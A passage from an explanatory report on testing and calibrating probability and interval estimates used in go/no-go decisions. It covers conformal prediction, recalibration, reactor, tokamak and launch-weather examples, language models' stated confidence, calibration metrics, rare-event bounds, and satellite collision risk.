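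5. Use the 90th smallest error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 5 knots, the interval for tomorrow is 25 to 35 knots.

The method works because, if tomorrow resembles the 99 held-out days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. The method doesn't require a good model or a bell-shaped distribution, but a poor model gets wider intervals.

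A prediction set uses a score instead of the error. The score is 100% minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the 90th smallest score is 85%, the set for a new case contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The method takes almost no computing, but the held-out cases can't be used for training, and a strict target requires many of them. With 99 held-out cases, a 99% target uses the largest error among them, and any higher target gives an infinitely wide interval. A team would need at least 9,999 held-out cases to miss no more than 1 case in 10,000, the rate required by the threshold for losing a vehicle in the earlier example.

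The guarantee assumes that the new cases and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. A new season or a replaced sensor can break this assumption. Readings taken a second apart can also break it, because they are nearly identical, and 99 of them contain much less information than 99 readings from separate days.

The guarantee is only an average over cases, so coverage can be 90% overall but much lower on stormy days. It is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. A different set of 99 days would have given a different 90th smallest error, and the coverage a team gets from one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

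*Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne, 2026) describes two ways to reduce the imbalance between easy and difficult cases. One is to sort the held-out cases into groups, such as settled and stormy days, and run the procedure separately in each. This guarantees coverage within each group, but each group needs enough cases of its own, and all intervals within a group have the same width.

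The other is to divide each error by that case's estimated difficulty. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, a day with an estimated difficulty of 1.5 knots gets an interval of plus or minus 3 knots, and a day with a difficulty of 4 gets plus or minus 8. For a prediction of 30 knots, the wider interval reaches 38, which is above the fuelling limit. The overall guarantee still holds if the difficulty estimates are poor, but the intervals will then be too wide on some days and too narrow on others. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case from a finite number of held-out cases without further assumptions.

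Nichols and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts how strongly the materials in reactor fuel interact with neutrons. They had 10,000 simulations of a fuel pin, each with a different mixture of 90 nuclides. To gauge the difficulty of each case, they trained two small networks, one to estimate the original network's error and the other to estimate the random noise in the simulations. At the same coverage, the intervals were much narrower than those from grouping the cases, and true values that fell outside an interval were much closer to it. The original network needed no retraining, which matters for a plant that has already spent months approving one.

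### A comparison on reactor data

Testing several methods on the same data shows most clearly how much the choice of method matters. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and tried most of these methods on two problems. For one problem, they generated 1,000 data points with noise that grew tenfold from the edges of the range to the middle. They knew the correct 95% interval at every point, so they could see which methods widened their intervals in the right places.

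The other used measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. Staff irradiate copper wires alongside the fuel to measure how the neutron flux varies with height. The models predicted this profile from the control rod positions. The measurements had a random error of about 7%, and past rod positions covered only about 100 of the possible 600 millimetres.

| Method | Intervals followed the changing noise in the generated data | Width of 95% intervals for SAFARI-1 fuel |
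|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Closely | Narrowest |
| Bayesian neural network | Slightly | Intermediate |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | Widest |
| Gaussian process | No | Not compared |
| Split conformal | No | Not compared |
| Conformal, scaled by difficulty with decision trees | Closely | Not compared |

Scaling the intervals by difficulty worked well only when the second model predicted the errors well. When Wu and colleagues used a neural network as the second model instead of decision trees, the intervals were wrong over much of the range.

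The results also reflect how Wu and colleagues set up each method. Their Gaussian process assumed constant noise, so it could not have tracked the change in noise, and their Bayesian network had only 10 neurons in each layer, while the network they used for dropout had up to 500. On the reactor data, all three kinds of network predicted the flux closely but gave different uncertainty estimates. Wu and colleagues consider the ensemble's narrow intervals possibly overconfident and dropout's wide ones cautious. Width alone isn't enough to judge this, because a narrow interval is better than a wide one if it still contains 95% of the measurements. An operator who saw only one of these intervals couldn't tell that another standard method gave a different one.

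### Recalibration after training

Recalibration takes a finished model's scores and adjusts them to match the outcomes of held-out cases. It usually works on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0 means 50%, and each step away from 0 moves the probability closer to 0% or 100%. To convert a score s back, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A raw score of 3 therefore gives 95%.

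*Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number, the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the score of 3 becomes 1.5, and the probability falls from 95% to 82%. Developers choose the temperature that makes the held-out outcomes most probable. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Because developers fit only one number, a small set of held-out cases can be enough. But a prediction of 50% always stays at 50%, so the method can't correct a model that consistently overestimates the risk.

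*Platt scaling* fits a multiplier a and a shift b, which turn the original score s into a × s + b. The overconfident forecaster B from the launch-weather example shows how this differs from temperature scaling. She gave 1% on days when violations happened 10% of the time, and 95% on days when they happened 60% of the time. The best single temperature for her 100 days is about 2.8, which turns her 1% into 16% and her 95% into 74%. Both are closer to the observed rates but too high, because she overstated the risk on the 40 days she gave 95% by more than she understated it on the others. Platt scaling with a multiplier of 0.345 and a shift of −0.61 gives 10% and 60%, which match the observed rates.

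Platt scaling can match B perfectly because she uses only two probabilities. With many different scores, the true relationship between score and probability may not follow the curve that Platt scaling assumes. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose a developer sorts the held-out cases by score into four equal groups, and the event happened in 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% of them. The middle two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 25%. In practice it starts from individual cases instead of groups. Because it is more flexible than Platt scaling, it needs much more data. With few cases, it can produce a probability of 0% just because the event hasn't happened yet at the lowest scores.

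All three methods take little compute and depend on the held-out cases resembling future ones. They correct the probabilities without adding information. For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier leave the order of cases unchanged, so discrimination stays the same. Isotonic regression can change the order only by giving the same probability to cases that had different ones before.

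### A calibrated ensemble on the TCV tokamak

*Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (Poels, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) combined an ensemble with temperature scaling to classify the confinement state of plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. A plasma usually starts in a low-confinement state, in which it loses energy quickly, and experimenters try to move it into a high-confinement state. It may oscillate rapidly between the two, which is called dithering. Experts normally identify the state by inspecting each run's signals, which takes too long for thousands of runs.

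One expert labelled 302 runs from 2003 to 2024, a total of about 450 seconds of plasma, of which only 24 were dithering. Poels and colleagues used 258 runs for training and choosing settings, 10 for recalibration and 34 for the final test.

The researchers built the ensemble from two kinds of model, a neural network that reads a stretch of signal over time and a set of decision trees that uses measurements from a single moment. They trained each kind on 26 different selections of signals, such as plasma shape, light emission or heating power. For each of the resulting 52 combinations, they trained four models on different parts of the data, 208 in all. They averaged each group of four and then applied temperature scaling, citing earlier evidence that recalibrating works better after averaging than before. Finally, they combined the 52 results, giving more weight to combinations that had been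 accurate and to those that were confident at that moment.

On the test runs, the full ensemble's agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. This average is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because most of the confidence values lay between 93% and 97%, in long stretches where the state was obvious. Poels and colleagues recognise this problem, and they checked the lower values separately and found generally good calibration there too.

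Accuracy dropped sharply within 5 milliseconds of a change of state. Confidence usually dropped there too, which is what a user needs. In the worst test run, the ensemble predicted high confinement for too long, but its confidence was low for most of the time it was wrong. In another run, it labelled a dithering phase as low confinement with only slightly reduced confidence, so a user relying on the estimate would probably have missed the error. When Poels and colleagues kept only the three-quarters of moments with the highest confidence, almost no errors remained.

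The neural networks alone slightly outperformed the full ensemble on both measures, and the best-calibrated of the 52 combinations was off by only 0.5 percentage points. The full ensemble was more useful when instruments failed. In one run, an optical sensor was saturated because its gain was too high. The neural networks relied heavily on that sensor and performed worst, while the decision trees still identified the main phases with high confidence, and the combined prediction matched the trees' prediction. Only about 64% of the runs had every signal available, so an ensemble that can work without some of its members can cover many more runs.

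The system analyses runs after they finish, and some of its inputs use measurements taken after the moment it is classifying. Poels and colleagues expect a real-time version to need only minor changes, but it could not use those inputs. The confidence estimates are also recalibrated on only 10 runs. These contain roughly 150,000 labelled moments, but moments from the same run are so alike that the number of independent cases is much closer to 10.

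### Detecting operator errors

Some control-room models are used to detect operator errors. Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection*, trained models to do this for nuclear plants, using data from a physical test bed. After an incident, operators have to follow many variables at once to work out what happened, and if they misidentify the cause, they may take the wrong corrective action.

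They measured the uncertainty of each prediction with entropy and mutual information. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread and zero when one outcome has a probability of 100%. Mutual information is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model. Suppose two models each give a 50% chance that the operator made an error. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit and mutual information of 0. If one model gives 5% and the other 95%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the mutual information is 0.71 bits. In the first case, the signals seem ambiguous, and a supervisor might ask the operator what happened. In the second, the models disagree, which suggests they lack training data for this situation.

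Reddy and colleagues combined these measures with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to find which measurements made the predictions accurate and which made them uncertain. They conclude that the combination can explain the models' decisions and could help explain errors to operators. A test with operators is needed to find out whether they would then correct their errors sooner.

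### Confidence stated by language models

An operator can ask a language-model assistant, like those now entering nuclear plants, how confident it is in a prediction, and it will reply with a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a different kind of model trained on quantitative records, objects that this percentage is just more generated text. According to the paper, a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

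Evidence from inside the models partly supports this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is correct, but this signal is almost unrelated to the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the internal activity to align the two made the stated confidence better calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The models' next-word probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence did.

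Larger models give better confidence estimates, though not reliably. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence wouldn't fix this, because the models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

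Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. This varied the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Over all four ranges, models built to reason before answering had an average confidence of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. If this pattern holds in control rooms, confidence estimates will be most inflated on the unfamiliar, difficult questions where staff most need them.

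ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 newer models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. They scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as one of the two best.

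This score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the best models' results don't reflect calibration alone. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated a higher probability, so its stated confidence is useful even though it is generated text. But neither this test nor Michael and colleagues' included questions about plant equipment or procedures, and the gap between the two Gemini models shows that a good result for one model may not hold for another.

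To make a go or no-go decision, control room staff need the probability of a defined event within a defined period, from a model whose past estimates they have compared with outcomes. An assistant can retrieve that probability and show where it came from, but it shouldn't substitute its own. If staff also want a confidence estimate for the assistant's answers, they can treat the percentage it gives as a raw score. They would collect its answers to real questions from their plant, have experts mark them, and recalibrate the scores with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, separately for routine and difficult questions. They would have to repeat this whenever the supplier changed the assistant's model.

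## Testing whether the estimates are calibrated

A single outcome can't show whether a probability is calibrated. Two days before NASA's Crew-11 launch attempt of 31 July 2025, the 45th Weather Squadron (2025) gave a 15% probability of violating the launch weather rules. Weather then delayed the attempt, according to Space Explored's *Weather delays Crew 11 that might be a continued curse* (2025). The delay is little evidence against the forecast. It takes roughly 50 forecasts of 15% to tell whether violations actually occur 15% or 30% of the time.

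### Setting up the test

A team can test a model's estimates in six steps:

1. Define the event and the evidence that will settle whether it happened.
2. Choose the test period and the operating regimes, such as seasons or types of plasma, that need separate results.
3. Collect every estimate the model issued in that period, leaving out any case that developers used for training or recalibration.
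4. Group the cases by stated probability and compare each group with its outcomes.
5. Calculate summary scores.
6. If the model gives intervals, count how often they contained the true value.

The team should choose the event, period and regimes to test before it sees any results, so that it can't pick, for example, a summer in which the model did well.

For its lightning forecasts at Cape Canaveral, NASA counted a day as a lightning day if sensors detected at least one cloud-to-ground strike between 7 a.m. and midnight inside any of ten 5-nautical-mile warning circles, which leaves little room for argument. The probability of violating a launch weather rule is harder to score. The 45th Weather Squadron's *Launch Mission Execution Forecast* (2025) for a New Glenn rocket defines it as the chance of a violation at "any random time during the launch window", which in that case lasted 88 minutes.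 Suppose the weather broke a rule for 22 of those minutes. A forecast of 25% would be exactly right as the chance of a violation at a randomly chosen moment, but could be much too low as the chance of any violation during the window, which did occur.

The cases should also be independent, so on a tokamak the team should count runs, not moments.

### A test with five bins

Suppose a launch team has 200 days of forecasts, and the model only ever states one of five probabilities.

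| Stated probability | Days | Violations expected | Violations observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 14 | 35% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 9 | 45% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 16 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group, or bin, against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. Here the 20% point is well above the diagonal, because violations happened more often than the model predicted, and the 90% point is below it. Training slides from UCAR (2018), a US consortium for atmospheric research, show the share of forecasts in each bin beside its point, so readers can see which points are based on few cases.

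The number of cases matters because calibrated forecasts also miss the diagonal by chance. If the true violation rate in the last bin were 90%, 16 or fewer violations would still occur about 13% of the time. The gap at 20% is harder to attribute to chance, because if those forecasts were calibrated, 14 or more violations in 40 days would occur only about 2% of the time. But the team looked at five bins, and any of them could have shown a gap like this by chance, so it should check the 20% forecasts again on new days.

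The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a violation and 0 for none. A perfect score is 0. ConfidenceBench used the same score for language models. On a day rated at 20%, the squared difference is 0.64 if there is a violation and 0.04 if there isn't. The squared differences for the 200 days add up to 27.95, so the score is 0.140.

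This score mixes calibration with discrimination, but it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of days in each bin. Despite the name, lower is better. Here it is

(40 × 0.15² + 20 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.10²) / 200 = 0.006.

*Resolution* is the average squared gap between each bin's observed frequency and the overall frequency, which is 56 violations in 200 days, or 28%. It measures how well the forecasts separate good days from bad ones, and here it is 0.068. *Uncertainty* depends only on the weather and is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.202. The parts combine to 0.006 − 0.068 + 0.202 = 0.140. The split is exact here because all forecasts within a bin are the same, but it is approximate when a bin covers a range of probabilities.

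A forecaster who said 28% every day would have perfect reliability and no resolution, and would score 0.202. The model's score is 31% lower. Forecasters call this kind of improvement over a simple reference *skill*. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, explains that forecasts can be accurate just because the weather is easy to predict, and that comparing them with a reference accounts for this.

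### Calibration error and the threshold

Machine-learning papers more often report the *expected calibration error*. It uses the size of each gap instead of its square:

ECE = Σ (days in bin / all days) × |observed frequency − stated probability|.

For the 200 days it is (6 + 1 + 2) / 200, or 4.5 percentage points.

It is hard to judge whether that error is modest without knowing the sample size. A perfectly calibrated model with the same number of days in each bin would have an average error of about 4.1 points from chance alone. With 100 times as many days, chance would contribute only about 0.4 points. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on sample size among the measure's faults. Comparing a model tested on 200 cases with one tested on 20,000 is therefore misleading.

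The measure also gives an error at 90% the same weight as an equally large error at 20%, although only one of them may change the decision. With the launch costs used earlier (1 for standing down, 4 for a scrub after fuelling), the team stands down when the estimated chance of a violation is above 25%, so it goes ahead on the 40 days rated at 20%. Violations happened on 14 of those days (35%), so the team lost 56 units, 16 more than if it had stood down on all 40.

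Now take another model that is perfectly calibrated in four bins but predicts a 90% chance of a violation on 20 days, when violations happened on only 45% of them. Its calibration error is also 4.5 points, but its reliability term is more than three times as large, because squaring gives more weight to one large gap than to several small ones. Yet the error doesn't change the team's decision, because 45% and 90% are both above the threshold and the team is right to stand down.

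Wide bins can completely hide an error near the threshold. Suppose a bin runs from 20% to 30%. On 50 of its days the model's estimate was 22%, and violations happened on 15 of them (30%). On another 50 the estimate was 28%, and violations happened on 10 (20%). These estimates add up to 25 expected violations, and 25 happened, so the measured error is zero. But the threshold was between 22% and 28%, so the team went ahead on the first 50 days and stood down on the other 50. Given the observed rates, it should have done the opposite on all 100 days.

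*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with an unlimited number of cases, binning can understate a model's true calibration error but never overstate it, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. In a real sample, narrower bins contain fewer cases, and the added noise raises the measured error, so no number of bins avoids both problems.

The number of bins affects the measured calibration error more in some tests than in others. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's measured error on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model repeatedly stated 90%, 95% or 100% confidence, so small shifts in the bin edges moved large groups of answers into different bins. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label every pixel of an image. It found little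 change in error for most calibration methods between 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. Bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width, according to research reviewed in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025).

With any of these choices, an average over all cases doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate near the threshold. To check that, the team should examine the cases on each side of the threshold separately, for example those rated at 15–25% and at 25–35%. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a local calibration index that measures the error within a chosen range of probabilities. The team can also compare the expected and actual losses from its decisions. Over the 200 days, it expected to lose 112 units and lost 136, a gap large enough to prompt a closer look at the 20% bin.

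*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a single disaster barely affects an average calibration error. In a sample of 200 cases, a disaster that the model rated as impossible raises the error by at most half a percentage point.

### Checking intervals

The basic test for a model that predicts a range is to count how many true values fell inside the predicted ranges. Of 100 independent 90% intervals, about 90 should contain the true value, and a count from 84 to 96 is compatible with chance variation.

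The team should count coverage separately for each regime. If a wind model's intervals contain the true value on 77 of 80 calm days and 13 of 20 squally ones, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage on squally days is 65%. The team should also count the misses above and below the interval separately, because only wind above it may break a limit. If all of a 90% interval's misses are above it, the wind exceeds the upper end twice as often as it would if the misses were evenly split.

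Judging models by coverage alone would favour intervals so wide that they always contain the true value, so the team should also compare interval widths among models that have the right coverage in every regime.

Some models predict a full distribution. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, tests such forecasts with several measures, including a histogram of where the true value fell in each predicted distribution. If the distributions are calibrated, a tenth of the true values fall in each tenth of the distribution. If too many fall at both ends, the distributions are too narrow.

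### Events too rare to count

Bins need events, and for accidents there may be none. An uneventful record still limits how high the accident rate can be. If the chance of an accident is p in each of n independent and comparable cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this equals 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for large n is

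p ≈ 3 / n.

Supporting a claim that the accident rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an accident. If one accident happens among them, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the team would need more than 47,000 cases in total, with no further accident, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

Thorp and Kapel (2006), in *Environmental Support to Space Launch*, report 370 launches between October 1988 and September 2002 from the range that includes Cape Canaveral. By NASA's account, none of them triggered or intercepted lightning. The 95% upper bound on the chance of either happening under the lightning rules is therefore about 3/370, or 1 in 120 per launch. The true chance may be far lower, but 370 launches are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 launches without such an event, or more than 1,100 years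 at the launch rate of that period.

Even 30,000 uneventful cases are evidence only about the average risk across those cases. A model might give the same tiny probability to 29,900 safe cases and 100 dangerous ones, and all 30,000 could still easily pass without incident.

Near misses are more common than accidents, but using them to test a low accident rate takes fewer cases only if other evidence, such as a physical test of the last barrier, shows how rarely a near miss becomes an accident. Suppose 1% of cases produce a near miss. For the accident rate to be no higher than 1 in 10,000, no more than 1 near miss in 100 can become an accident. To show this from the record alone, the team needs 300 near misses without an accident, which takes 30,000 cases. This method also misses accidents that happen without any near miss.

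A simulator can supply 30,000 cases in a day, but these test only whether the model agrees with the simulator. They can't test whether the simulator is right about conditions that nobody has measured. For example, a simulator that left out the stray signal that caused the loss of Atlas-Centaur 67 would have shown the rocket surviving the lightning strike in every run.

The team can test the model against real outcomes by using less severe events, but it then has to assume that the model predicts severe events equally well. Wind warnings at the Cape show why that assumption is risky. Thorp and Kapel scored the warnings by the share of all events and warnings that were timely, correct forecasts. The score was 31% for thunderstorm winds of 35–49 knots and 7–8% for winds of 50 knots or more. This score tends to be lower for rarer events, so the drop doesn't measure skill alone. Still, judging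 the forecasts of damaging winds by those of milder winds would have been far too optimistic.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

A no-go decision often removes the evidence that would have tested the estimate. If operators move a satellite because a model predicts a collision, and nothing hits it, they can't tell whether the manoeuvre saved it. The same problem arises when a tokamak's protection system ends a run. The record is then *censored*, meaning that it contains few or no outcomes for cases where the estimated risk was above the no-go threshold.

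The remaining cases can mislead too, because people use information that the model lacks. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of failure on each of 100 occasions, and ten would fail if the crew always went ahead. The crew checks other evidence and calls off 20, including six of those ten. Of the 80 that go ahead, four (5%) fail. The model then appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If developers recalibrate it to give 5%, the crew may stop making the extra checks that prevented failures.

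Weather forecasts are easier to check because the weather can be observed whether or not the rocket flies. After the Challenger accident in 1986 grounded the space shuttle, a group of forecasters in Houston began writing landing forecasts every weekday and checking them against the weather. Bellue's *The Evolution of Daily Forecast Verification for Shuttle Landing Sites* reports that by October 2003 the group had made nearly 43,000 forecasts for sites in the United States, Europe and Africa, with lead times from 30 minutes to three days. The group scored each one as go or no-go under simplified landing rules. It called a go forecast followed by no-go weather a "bust", and a no-go forecast followed by good weather a "missed opportunity". Missed opportunities would have been much harder to count if the group had only had real landings to work from.

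Before the shuttle flew again in 1988, a panel of flight controllers asked the forecasting group to show that 95% of its go forecasts were correct. Meeting that target limits wrong go forecasts but is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always said go would meet it at any site where the weather was good on 95% of days. The group later added skill scores and tracked missed opportunities, when it forecast no-go but the weather turned out to be good.

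Even for weather, someone has to keep recording conditions after a launch is scrubbed. Roeder and Rapp (2019) compiled how often each lightning rule was broken during launch attempts at the Cape from 2005 to 2017. Forecasters can use these frequencies as a baseline, but companies may not attempt a launch when the forecast is bad, so the worst days are probably under-represented.

When a decision prevents anyone from seeing what would otherwise have happened, the best remedy is to run the model silently before anyone acts on its estimates. Developers record the estimates while staff make decisions as before, so at least the model's own predictions don't affect which outcomes can be observed. Developers can also test the model on archived runs from before the protection system existed. Neither method helps if staff were already avoiding the dangerous cases by other means.

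### The record of launch weather forecasts

Thorp and Kapel attribute 94 of the 185 scrubs at the Cape's range between 1988 and 2002 to weather. *Space Weather Support to Launch* (Winters, 2015) attributes nearly half of the scrubs up to mid-2015 to weather. These counts don't show whether anyone had predicted that weather would stop those launches.

Thorp and Kapel examined predictions using almost four years of records from 2000 to 2004, but they scored yes-or-no warnings rather than the probability of violation. These warnings protect ground crews and equipment as well as launches.

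| Event at the Cape's range | False alarms as a share of false alarms and timely warnings |
|---|---|
| Lightning within 5 nautical miles | 49% |
| Rain of 1 inch or more | 57% |
| Hail | 89% |
| Thunderstorm winds of 50 knots or more | 92% |

In an average year forecasters issued 1,429 lightning advisories, of which 574 (40%) were unnecessary. That share leaves out warnings that were right but late. Thorp and Kapel estimated that the false alarms cost at least $10.5 million a year in idle shuttle workers, assuming that each stopped 400 people for an hour. Some events were too rare to judge how well they were forecast. For example, heavy rain, defined as 2 inches in 12 hours, occurred only eight times.

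The false alarms alone don't show that forecasters predict too many events, though Thorp and Kapel take them as a sign of it. If a missed strike does much more harm than an idle hour, forecasters should warn even when the probability of lightning is low. A calibrated forecaster who warns whenever that probability exceeds 25% could be wrong on up to 75% of warnings and still be right to issue them. Yes-or-no warnings don't include the forecaster's probability, so they can't be used to check whether it was calibrated.

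The wind warnings are harder to defend. Forecasters gave the desired hour's notice for only about 30% of the 27 thunderstorm winds of 50 knots or more, whereas a low warning threshold should catch most events. Frequent false alarms together with frequent misses suggest poor discrimination at any threshold, although 27 events is a small sample.

Later work by NASA's Applied Meteorology Unit tested actual probabilities. The unit built equations that give the daily chance of lightning at the Cape from balloon measurements, wind patterns and the time of year. On three years of test data, the unit found that a second version improved the Brier score by 25% over the historical frequency for the date, 56% over an older thunderstorm index, and 8% over the first version. The 8% is a five-month average. The improvement was 19% in July, but the second version was slightly worse in August.

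The first version underestimated lightning by 5.9% on average, and the second by 0.4%. However, the reliability diagram is labelled 1989–2005, the whole span of the data, so it may include cases the developers used to fit the equations.

Two attempts to improve on the second version failed. One, the third version, used separate equations for five parts of the lightning season. The other, described in *Objective Lightning Probability Forecasting for Kennedy Space Center* (Bauman and Crawford, 2012), used 23 years of data. Its equations beat four other methods but not the second version, which stayed in use. The unit found that more data and a newer model didn't guarantee better forecasts before forecasters relied on the new equations. However, the tests cover only the equations, and forecasters adjust the result with their own judgement before they brief it.

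Other studies come closer to the launch rules but don't test them as a whole. *Verifying Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Temperature Levels* (Chamhitt, Herbster and colleagues, 2024) checked one input to the lightning rules. *Determining the Probability of Violating Upper-Level Wind Constraints* describes a tool that Shafer and Brock built to calculate the probability that winds will exceed the limits for missile launches at Vandenberg. They fitted standard curves to wind measurements from 1994 to 2011, and the resulting seasonal probabilities ranged from 0% to 7%. They don't report how often the winds actually exceeded the limits.

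None of these studies compares the Cape's own probability of violation with the weather that followed. There is therefore public evidence that the lightning equations are calibrated, but no public test of the probability that launch teams receive.

### Monitoring in service

A model that passes its test can lose its calibration later, for instance when staff replace a sensor. The simplest safeguard is to compare two running totals, expected events and observed events. After each case, the team adds the stated probability to the expected total and, if the event happened, adds 1 to the observed total. Suppose the last 100 forecasts were all 12%. The expected total is 12, and chance typically moves the observed total about 3 either way. The team might decide in advance to withdraw the estimate if 22 or more events happen. If the model were still calibrated, that many would happen well under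 1% of the time in any single check.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false trigger, and a total that covers years of good forecasts reacts slowly to a recent fault. A *cumulative sum* handles both problems better. To detect a doubling of the odds, the team starts at zero and updates the sum after each forecast of probability p:

- if the event happens, add ln(2 / (1 + p));
- if it doesn't, subtract ln(1 + p), but never go below zero.

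For forecasts of 10%, each event adds 0.60 to the sum and each non-event subtracts 0.10. With an alarm set to trigger at 3, the team would on average detect doubled odds in fewer than 100 forecasts, and would get a false alarm about once every several hundred forecasts. The team can check such figures for its own mix of forecasts by simulating outcomes that match the stated probabilities. It should keep a separate sum for forecasts near the threshold, and a similar one to detect events that happen less often than forecast, since estimates that are too high also lead to bad decisions.

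So few accidents are expected that a record without any can't confirm the estimates, but a single accident can be strong evidence against them. If a team has made 200 go calls at a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 each, it expects 0.02 accidents. If the estimates were right, the chance of even one accident would be about 2%, which is a reason to doubt that an accident was just bad luck. In the meantime, the team can monitor near misses, interval coverage and other measures that provide enough data to test the estimates.

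The trigger for withdrawing the estimate should be in writing before the model enters service, along with who withdraws it and what replaces it, such as a historical frequency or a stricter hard limit. Staff who decide this during a countdown will have reasons to wait for more data. After developers recalibrate the model, it needs a test on new cases before it returns to service, because they used the cases that set off the trigger to correct it.

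## How poor data can lower a computed risk in satellite collision warnings

Satellite collisions are so rare that operators can hardly test a predicted collision probability against outcomes, so they must rely on the calculation behind it. Once tracking data are poor enough, however, making them worse lowers the computed probability, even though the satellites are no safer. Specialists call this effect dilution, and they disagree about how operators should respond to it.

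### From warning to decision

A warning usually arrives about a week before two objects pass close to each other, and trackers update the predicted positions about three times a day. The operator has to decide by the manoeuvre commitment point, the last moment when an avoidance manoeuvre can take effect in time. That point is often one or two days before closest approach. The operator either leaves the satellite on its planned orbit (go) or moves it (no-go).

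In the August revision of its collision-avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) recommends a manoeuvre if the collision probability at that point is above 1 in 10,000. More cautious operators can use 1 in 100,000. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability to about 1 in 300,000 or lower, without raising the probability for any other encounter above the threshold. NASA defends 1 in 10,000 as a widely accepted balance between safety and disruption, rather than deriving it from costs. Under the cost formula given earlier, that threshold suits an operator for whom a collision is about 10,000 times as costly as a manoeuvre.

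Most encounters turn out to be low-risk once trackers have more data, so an operator who waits can often cancel the manoeuvre. But a late manoeuvre has to be larger, and NASA offers no general rule for choosing between waiting and manoeuvring early.

The operator also has to check that the data can support a decision, because a manoeuvre based on bad data could make a collision more likely. NASA usually advises against acting if trackers have extrapolated an object's orbit over a longer period than their observations cover. Newman (2025) explains in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* that NASA and the US Department of Defense can compute different collision probabilities for the same encounter because they use different data, without either being wrong.

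### Why worse tracking lowers the probability

The standard calculation considers the plane in which the two objects pass each other, at right angles to their relative velocity. Let d be the estimated distance between them at closest approach and r their combined radius, so that they collide if the true distance is less than r. Suppose the position error has the same standard deviation σ in every direction and is much larger than r. The true relative position then follows a bell-shaped distribution around the estimate. Its density at the point of a direct hit is exp(−d²/2σ²) / (2πσ²), and multiplying this by the area of the collision circle, πr², gives

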